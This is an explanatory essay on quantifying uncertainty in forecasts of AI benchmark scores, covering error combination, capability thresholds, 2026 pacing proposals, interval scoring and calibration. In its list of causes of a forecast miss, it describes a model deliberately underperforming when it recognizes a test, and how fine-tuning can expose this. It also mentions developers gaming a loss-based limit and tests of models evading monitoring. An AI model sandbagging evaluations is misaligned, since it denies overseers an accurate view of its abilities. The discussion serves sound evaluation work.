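Suppose a lab forecasts that its next model will score 70% on a fixed benchmark. It estimates standard deviations of 0.8 points for evaluation noise, 1.0 for run-to-run variation and 3.0 for extrapolation error. All the numbers in this example are invented.

### From separate errors to one range

The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation in points is

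$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 1.0^2 + 3.0^2} = \sqrt{10.64} = 3.26$$

Extrapolation error makes up 85% of the variance. Removing evaluation noise would lower the total only to 3.16, while halving the extrapolation error would lower it to 1.97.

The lab then converts the forecast to the logit scale, which gives ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Dividing a small error in the score by $p(1-p)$ converts it to this scale, so the standard deviation becomes 0.0326/0.21, or 0.155. The 95% range is 0.847 ± 1.96 × 0.155, which runs from 0.543 to 1.152. Converting each end back with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ gives a score range of 63.2% to 76.0%.

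Now suppose that the model has a new architecture and the curve comes from older ones. Eight past architectures have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. Uncertainty about the average raises the 6 to 6.4. With Higgins and colleagues' choice of six degrees of freedom for eight architectures, the multiplier is 2.447 and the architecture part is ±15.6 points, or ±0.742 on the logit scale. The other errors contribute ±0.304. Half-widths of independent errors combine in roughly the same way as standard deviations:

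$$\sqrt{0.742^2 + 0.304^2} = 0.802$$

The range is now 0.045 to 1.649, or 51% to 84%. Simulating the two errors and adding them gives almost the same range. Combining the errors in percentage points instead would have given 53% to 87%, and for a central forecast of 90% the upper end would have been above 100%.

Finally, the lab trains small models of both designs and finds no difference between them. It puts the error of this comparison, as a guide to the large model, at 4 points. Precedent and pilots both suggest an effect of zero, so the central forecast stays at 70%, but the uncertainty falls:

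$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{1/40.5 + 1/16} = 11.5$$

Adding the 10.64 from the other errors gives a variance of 22.1, which is a standard deviation of 4.70 points, or 0.224 on the logit scale. The 95% range is 0.847 ± 0.439, or 60% to 78%. The pilots removed almost three quarters of the width that the new architecture added to the range, without changing the forecast.

### Correlated errors and double counting

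These sums assume that the errors are independent. If they aren't, each pair adds another term:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

In the last step of the example, the extrapolation error (3.0 points) and the remaining architecture error (3.4 points) could easily be correlated. If the lab uses the same old-design pilots to fit the curve and to measure the gap between designs, a pilot that scores high by chance makes the curve too high and the measured gap too low, so the two errors partly cancel. The errors could also have the same sign, for example if the large model goes through a new stage of post-training that the pilots didn't have, and the new design gains more from it than the old one would have. The score would then be above the curve, and the gap between designs would be larger than the pilots suggested.

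| Correlation | Total standard deviation | 95% range | Chance of more than 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 points | 63% to 76% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 4.7 points | 60% to 78% | 0.8% |
| +0.5 | 5.7 points | 58% to 80% | 2.3% |

The range changes by a few points, but the chance of a very high score changes by a factor of more than 40. The correlation is very hard to estimate directly. With eight past forecasts and a measured correlation of zero, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Backtesting the whole forecast, including the allowance for architecture, is usually better because the resulting errors already reflect any correlation.

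Backtests create the opposite problem, double counting. Suppose the 3.0 points in the example were the typical error of past forecasts instead of the uncertainty of the curve. Each of those errors is the difference between a forecast and one measured score, so it already includes evaluation noise and run-to-run variation. The total is then 3.0 points rather than 3.26, and the range is 63.8% to 75.5%. The difference is small here, but with 2.0 points of evaluation noise, 2.5 of run-to-run variation and a typical backtest error of 4.0, a forecaster who combined all three would get 5.1 points instead of 4.0, and the range would be 28% too wide.

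Sometimes the new test is noisier than the old ones. Suppose the backtests averaged eight attempts per question, with 0.7 points of noise, and the new model will get one attempt, with 2.0 points of noise. The forecaster should square the typical backtest error, subtract the square of the old noise, add the square of the new noise, and take the square root. With a typical backtest error of 3.0 points, the total is √(3.0² − 0.7² + 2.0²), or about 3.5 points.

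The 6-point architecture allowance, measured across eight designs, also includes noise. Subtracting that noise (again with a standard error of 2.5 points per design) narrows the range slightly, from 51–84% to 53–83%. If the backtests span several changes of architecture, as backtests of trends by release date normally do, their errors already include the architecture effect, and the forecaster shouldn't add a separate allowance for it.

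### From a range to a decision

Often the person asking for a forecast only needs to know whether the score will pass some level. Suppose the level is 80%, which is 1.386 on the logit scale and 0.539 above the forecast. For the known architecture, that difference is 3.5 standard deviations, so the chance of passing 80% is about 0.03%. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of a normal distribution, but even if the standard deviation were 50% larger, the chance would be only 1%.

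For the new architecture before any pilots, dividing the half-width of 0.802 by 2.447 gives an equivalent standard deviation of 0.328. The 80% level is 1.65 of these standard deviations from the central forecast of 70%, and under Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, about 8% of results fall beyond it. In the other case, the central forecast is also 70%, but the chance of passing 80% is negligible.

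If preparing for a score above 80% costs $C$, and being unprepared for one costs $L$, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of such a score exceeds $C/L$, which is 5% if $L$ is 20 times $C$. The last column of this table shows the central forecast at which the chance reaches 5%.

| Case | 95% range | Chance of passing 80% | Forecast at which to start preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known architecture | 63% to 76% | 0.03% | 76% |
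| New architecture, no pilots | 51% to 84% | 8% | 68% |
| New architecture, after pilots | 60% to 78% | 0.8% | 73% |

This matters for rules that take effect at a capability level, which many developers already have. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development or deployment. If a rule compares only the central forecast with the level, it treats all three cases in the table alike and requires nothing in any of them.

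A rule can instead use the upper end of the range. In the example, a rule that applies when the upper end of the 95% range is above 80% would cover the new architecture until the pilot results were in, but would not cover the other two cases. This fits how companies already argue. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others justify deploying models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk. The rule would also give a developer a reason to train pilots, since a narrower range would exempt it. But understating the uncertainty would have the same effect without the expense of pilots, so someone other than the developer would need to check the record of past ranges.

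Once the model exists, most of the uncertainty is gone. If only evaluation noise of 0.8 points remains, a 5% cutoff corresponds to a measured score of about 79%. A rule based on measurement can therefore have a much smaller margin than one based on a forecast, but it takes effect only after training, when the developer already has the model and others may be able to steal it.

### Whether the pacing proposals allow for forecast error

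In November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals to pace AI development, meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, which is its logarithm. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that this post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or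 what would happen after a violation.

A developer can measure the loss throughout training and stop before the limit, so it doesn't need an accurate forecast to obey the rule. But forecast error affects estimates of when developers will reach the limit and how capable a model at the limit will be.

The timing is very uncertain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's most advanced internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If the limit were 0.70 (an invented figure), OpenAI would reach it in about two and a half months at the recent pace or almost a year and a half at the earlier one. A forecaster who had fitted the trend in January 2026 would have had no reason to include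 the faster pace in a 95% range.

Part of the change might be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has acknowledged using only a little held-out data, and that the change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the figures.

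Estimating how capable a model at the limit would be is a separate problem. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, describes loss as a good tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but a flawed basis for a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the post's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

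Those comparisons include the arrival of reasoning models, which changed post-training completely. The relation has been steadier within 2026. For seven of Anthropic's recent models, three of them unreleased, 机器之心 gives both figures:

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
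| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line through the first six models predicts 184.8 for the November model, which is off by only 1.5 points. But the ordinary 95% prediction interval is ±8.3 points, or about seven months of progress either way at 14 points a year. If regulators wanted to keep the index below 190, the line through all seven models would put the limit at a loss of 0.217. To be 95% confident that a model at the limit stays below 190, they would have to set it at about 0.225, the loss that Anthropic's November model already has. The evidence for either figure is thin, because all seven models come from one company and probably share much of their training, but the difference between the figures shows how much a limit can depend on whether it includes a margin for error.

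Pachocki acknowledged some of these difficulties. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four challenges in the post: comparing developers, the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor of the loss. Forecast error isn't on the list, although progress outside pretraining is a major cause of it.

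Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones may not be. 机器之心 lists several from Kaplan's post, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Gaming would bias forecasts rather than add noise. It would make models more capable than expected from their loss, so a relation fitted before the limit existed would give forecasts that are too low afterwards.

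Anthropic's main proposal, made in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is that developers wait before using a new frontier model for AI research. It depends less on forecasts. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin once the developer had trained the model, so nobody would have to predict its capabilities. Using a published model of AI progress, they also estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous AI model.

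Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment as applying to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Even after testing, it can be unclear whether a model does so. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the record had been 156, the model's score would have been below it, but its true capability could easily have been above it. A cautious version of the commitment would apply whenever the upper end of a model's interval passes the record.

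Kaplan's wider plan, as 机器之心 describes it, would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model's capabilities avoids most of the error in predicting them. However, none of these accounts of the two companies' proposals mentions a margin for error around a limit or a maximum acceptable probability of crossing it. Either could still be added in a sentence, since the limits don't have values yet.

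### Scoring one range

The interval score judges a range by both its width and its misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, and a result $x$, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x - u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. A range that contains the result scores its own width. A 95% range that misses also pays 2/0.05, or 40, for each point between the result and the nearer end. With the three ranges from the worked example, a result of 72% is a hit for all of them, and 79% is a miss for two:

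| Range | Score if the result is 72% | Score if the result is 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% to 76% | 13 | 13 + 40 × 3 = 133 |
| 60% to 78% | 18 | 18 + 40 × 1 = 58 |
| 51% to 84% | 33 | 33 |

The penalty of $2/\alpha$ gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. For a central 95% range, the penalty is 40 per point. Moving the upper end up by a point always worsens the score by 1 because the range is wider, but reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the result is above that end. The two effects balance when the chance of a result above the upper end is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is the correct chance for a central 95% range. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

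If the true standard deviation of the results is 3.26 points, the correct 95% range has an average score of about 15. A range half as wide averages 29 and one twice as wide averages 26, so being too confident worsens the score slightly more than being too cautious by the same factor. These are averages over many forecasts, and in any single forecast the narrow range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the result and getting the best score of the three.

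Interval scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same results, since every forecast tends to score worse on a benchmark that is hard to predict. A useful baseline is a simple forecast, such as the last model's score with a range based on how much earlier scores changed. If a complicated method doesn't score better than this baseline over a dozen results, its extra steps probably aren't helping.

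### How little a few forecasts reveal

Suppose a forecaster has published ten 90% ranges and seven contained the result. The expected number is nine, so this looks bad. But if every range really had a 90% chance, and the results were independent, the probability of seven or fewer hits would be

$$1 - \sum_{h=8}^{10}\binom{10}{h}\,0.9^h\,0.1^{10-h} = 0.07$$

If seven of ten results fall within the forecast ranges, that record is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 35% to 93%. Good records are just as hard to interpret, because a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of results in the long run still has a 38% chance of seeing eight or more of ten results fall within them.

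A reader can learn more from the same record by comparing two specific explanations. Suppose the reader initially thinks a forecaster's true coverage is equally likely to be 90% or 70%. Each miss then multiplies the odds of 70% by 3, and each hit multiplies them by 0.78. After seven hits and three misses, the odds are 4.6 to 1 in favour of 70%, which means an 82% probability that the forecaster is overconfident. That may be enough to justify widening the next range somewhat, but it isn't enough to reject the method.

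Detecting a moderate fault reliably takes far more results, and few people will ever forecast enough frontier models to get them. To have an 80% chance of noticing that 90% ranges contain only 80% of results, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a forecaster needs about 70 independent results.

The sizes of the errors give more information than a count of hits. A forecaster can divide each error on the logit scale by its stated standard deviation, square the results and add them up. If the ranges are sound and the errors normal, the sum over ten forecasts should be around 10 and will exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. When the true errors are twice as large as stated, this test detects the problem 92% of the time. Rejecting the ranges after seven or fewer hits detects it 85% of the time, with a slightly higher rate of false alarms. However, one very large miss can decide the outcome of the sum-of-squares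 test, and that miss may have come from a misconfigured benchmark run.

Both tests assume independent results, but ten benchmark scores from a single model are not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a sound forecaster gets seven or fewer hits rises from 7% to about 12%. Ten hits on one model are also weaker evidence of a sound forecaster than ten independent hits would be. The record should therefore list the number of models as well as the number of scores.

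### What to check after a miss

Say the model with the known architecture scores 79%. On the logit scale that is 3.1 standard deviations above the forecast. If the range was right, a result at least that high should happen by chance only about once in 1,000 forecasts. Before changing anything, the forecaster should compare the model's actual loss with its predicted loss. If a change of 0.01 in the loss moves the logit by 0.14, a loss 0.034 lower than predicted would explain the whole miss and place the problem in the first stage of the forecast. If the loss was as predicted, something went wrong between the loss and the score.

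The possible causes are best checked in this order, which starts with the ones that are easiest to test:

1. Test setup. The forecaster should compare the benchmark version, harness, prompt, effort level and number of attempts with the forecast target, and rerun the test if any of them differ. A different setup can easily explain a miss of 9 points. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the work by Pimpale and colleagues, gives separate forecasts for agents with and without optimized tools and prompts, and their two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 33 points apart. In Anthropic's comparison of index scores, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so even a careful chart can mix setups.

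2. Contamination. The model may have seen the questions or answers during training, or found them during the test. This raises scores, so it can explain a result of 79% but not one of 61%. The forecaster can test the model on new questions of similar difficulty, or compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A large drop on the newer questions suggests contamination, provided that older models don't show the same drop.

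3. A failed run. Here the score is usually too low. Spikes in the loss, corrupted data or a fault in the software that runs the finished model can all cause it. The developer can test earlier checkpoints and a second copy of the model on different hardware. An outsider can only look for the same weakness on other benchmarks and see whether an updated version removes it.

4. Deliberate underperformance. A model might recognize a test and do worse than it can, so this too explains only low scores. One check is to train the model briefly on correct solutions to similar problems. If its score jumps far more than such a small amount of training could teach it, the ability was probably there already. Larsen and colleagues suggest this kind of training for auditors who suspect that a company has hidden a model's abilities. The possibility deserves more attention as models get better at noticing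 tests. Of four recent Claude models in an Anthropic comparison, Fable 5.2 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour but the highest for awareness of being tested.

5. A wrong curve. This is the explanation that remains when the others fail. The forecaster should add the new result, fit several curves again and see whether other benchmarks missed in the same direction. The error also joins the backtests. If eight earlier errors had a root mean square of 3.0 points, adding one of 9 raises it to 4.1.

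If a wrong harness caused the discrepancy, a refitted curve will fit a mistaken score and carry the mistake into every later forecast. Refitting is a tempting first step because it takes minutes and needs nobody's cooperation.

Forecasters should run the first two checks on hits as well. A hit can come from two errors that cancel, such as a contaminated benchmark and a curve that was too high. Checking only the misses also inflates the recorded coverage. Suppose 80 of 100 scores fall inside a forecaster's 90% ranges. If the forecaster finds reasons to void half of the 20 misses but checks none of the hits, the recorded coverage will be 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the overconfident ranges will look almost perfectly calibrated.
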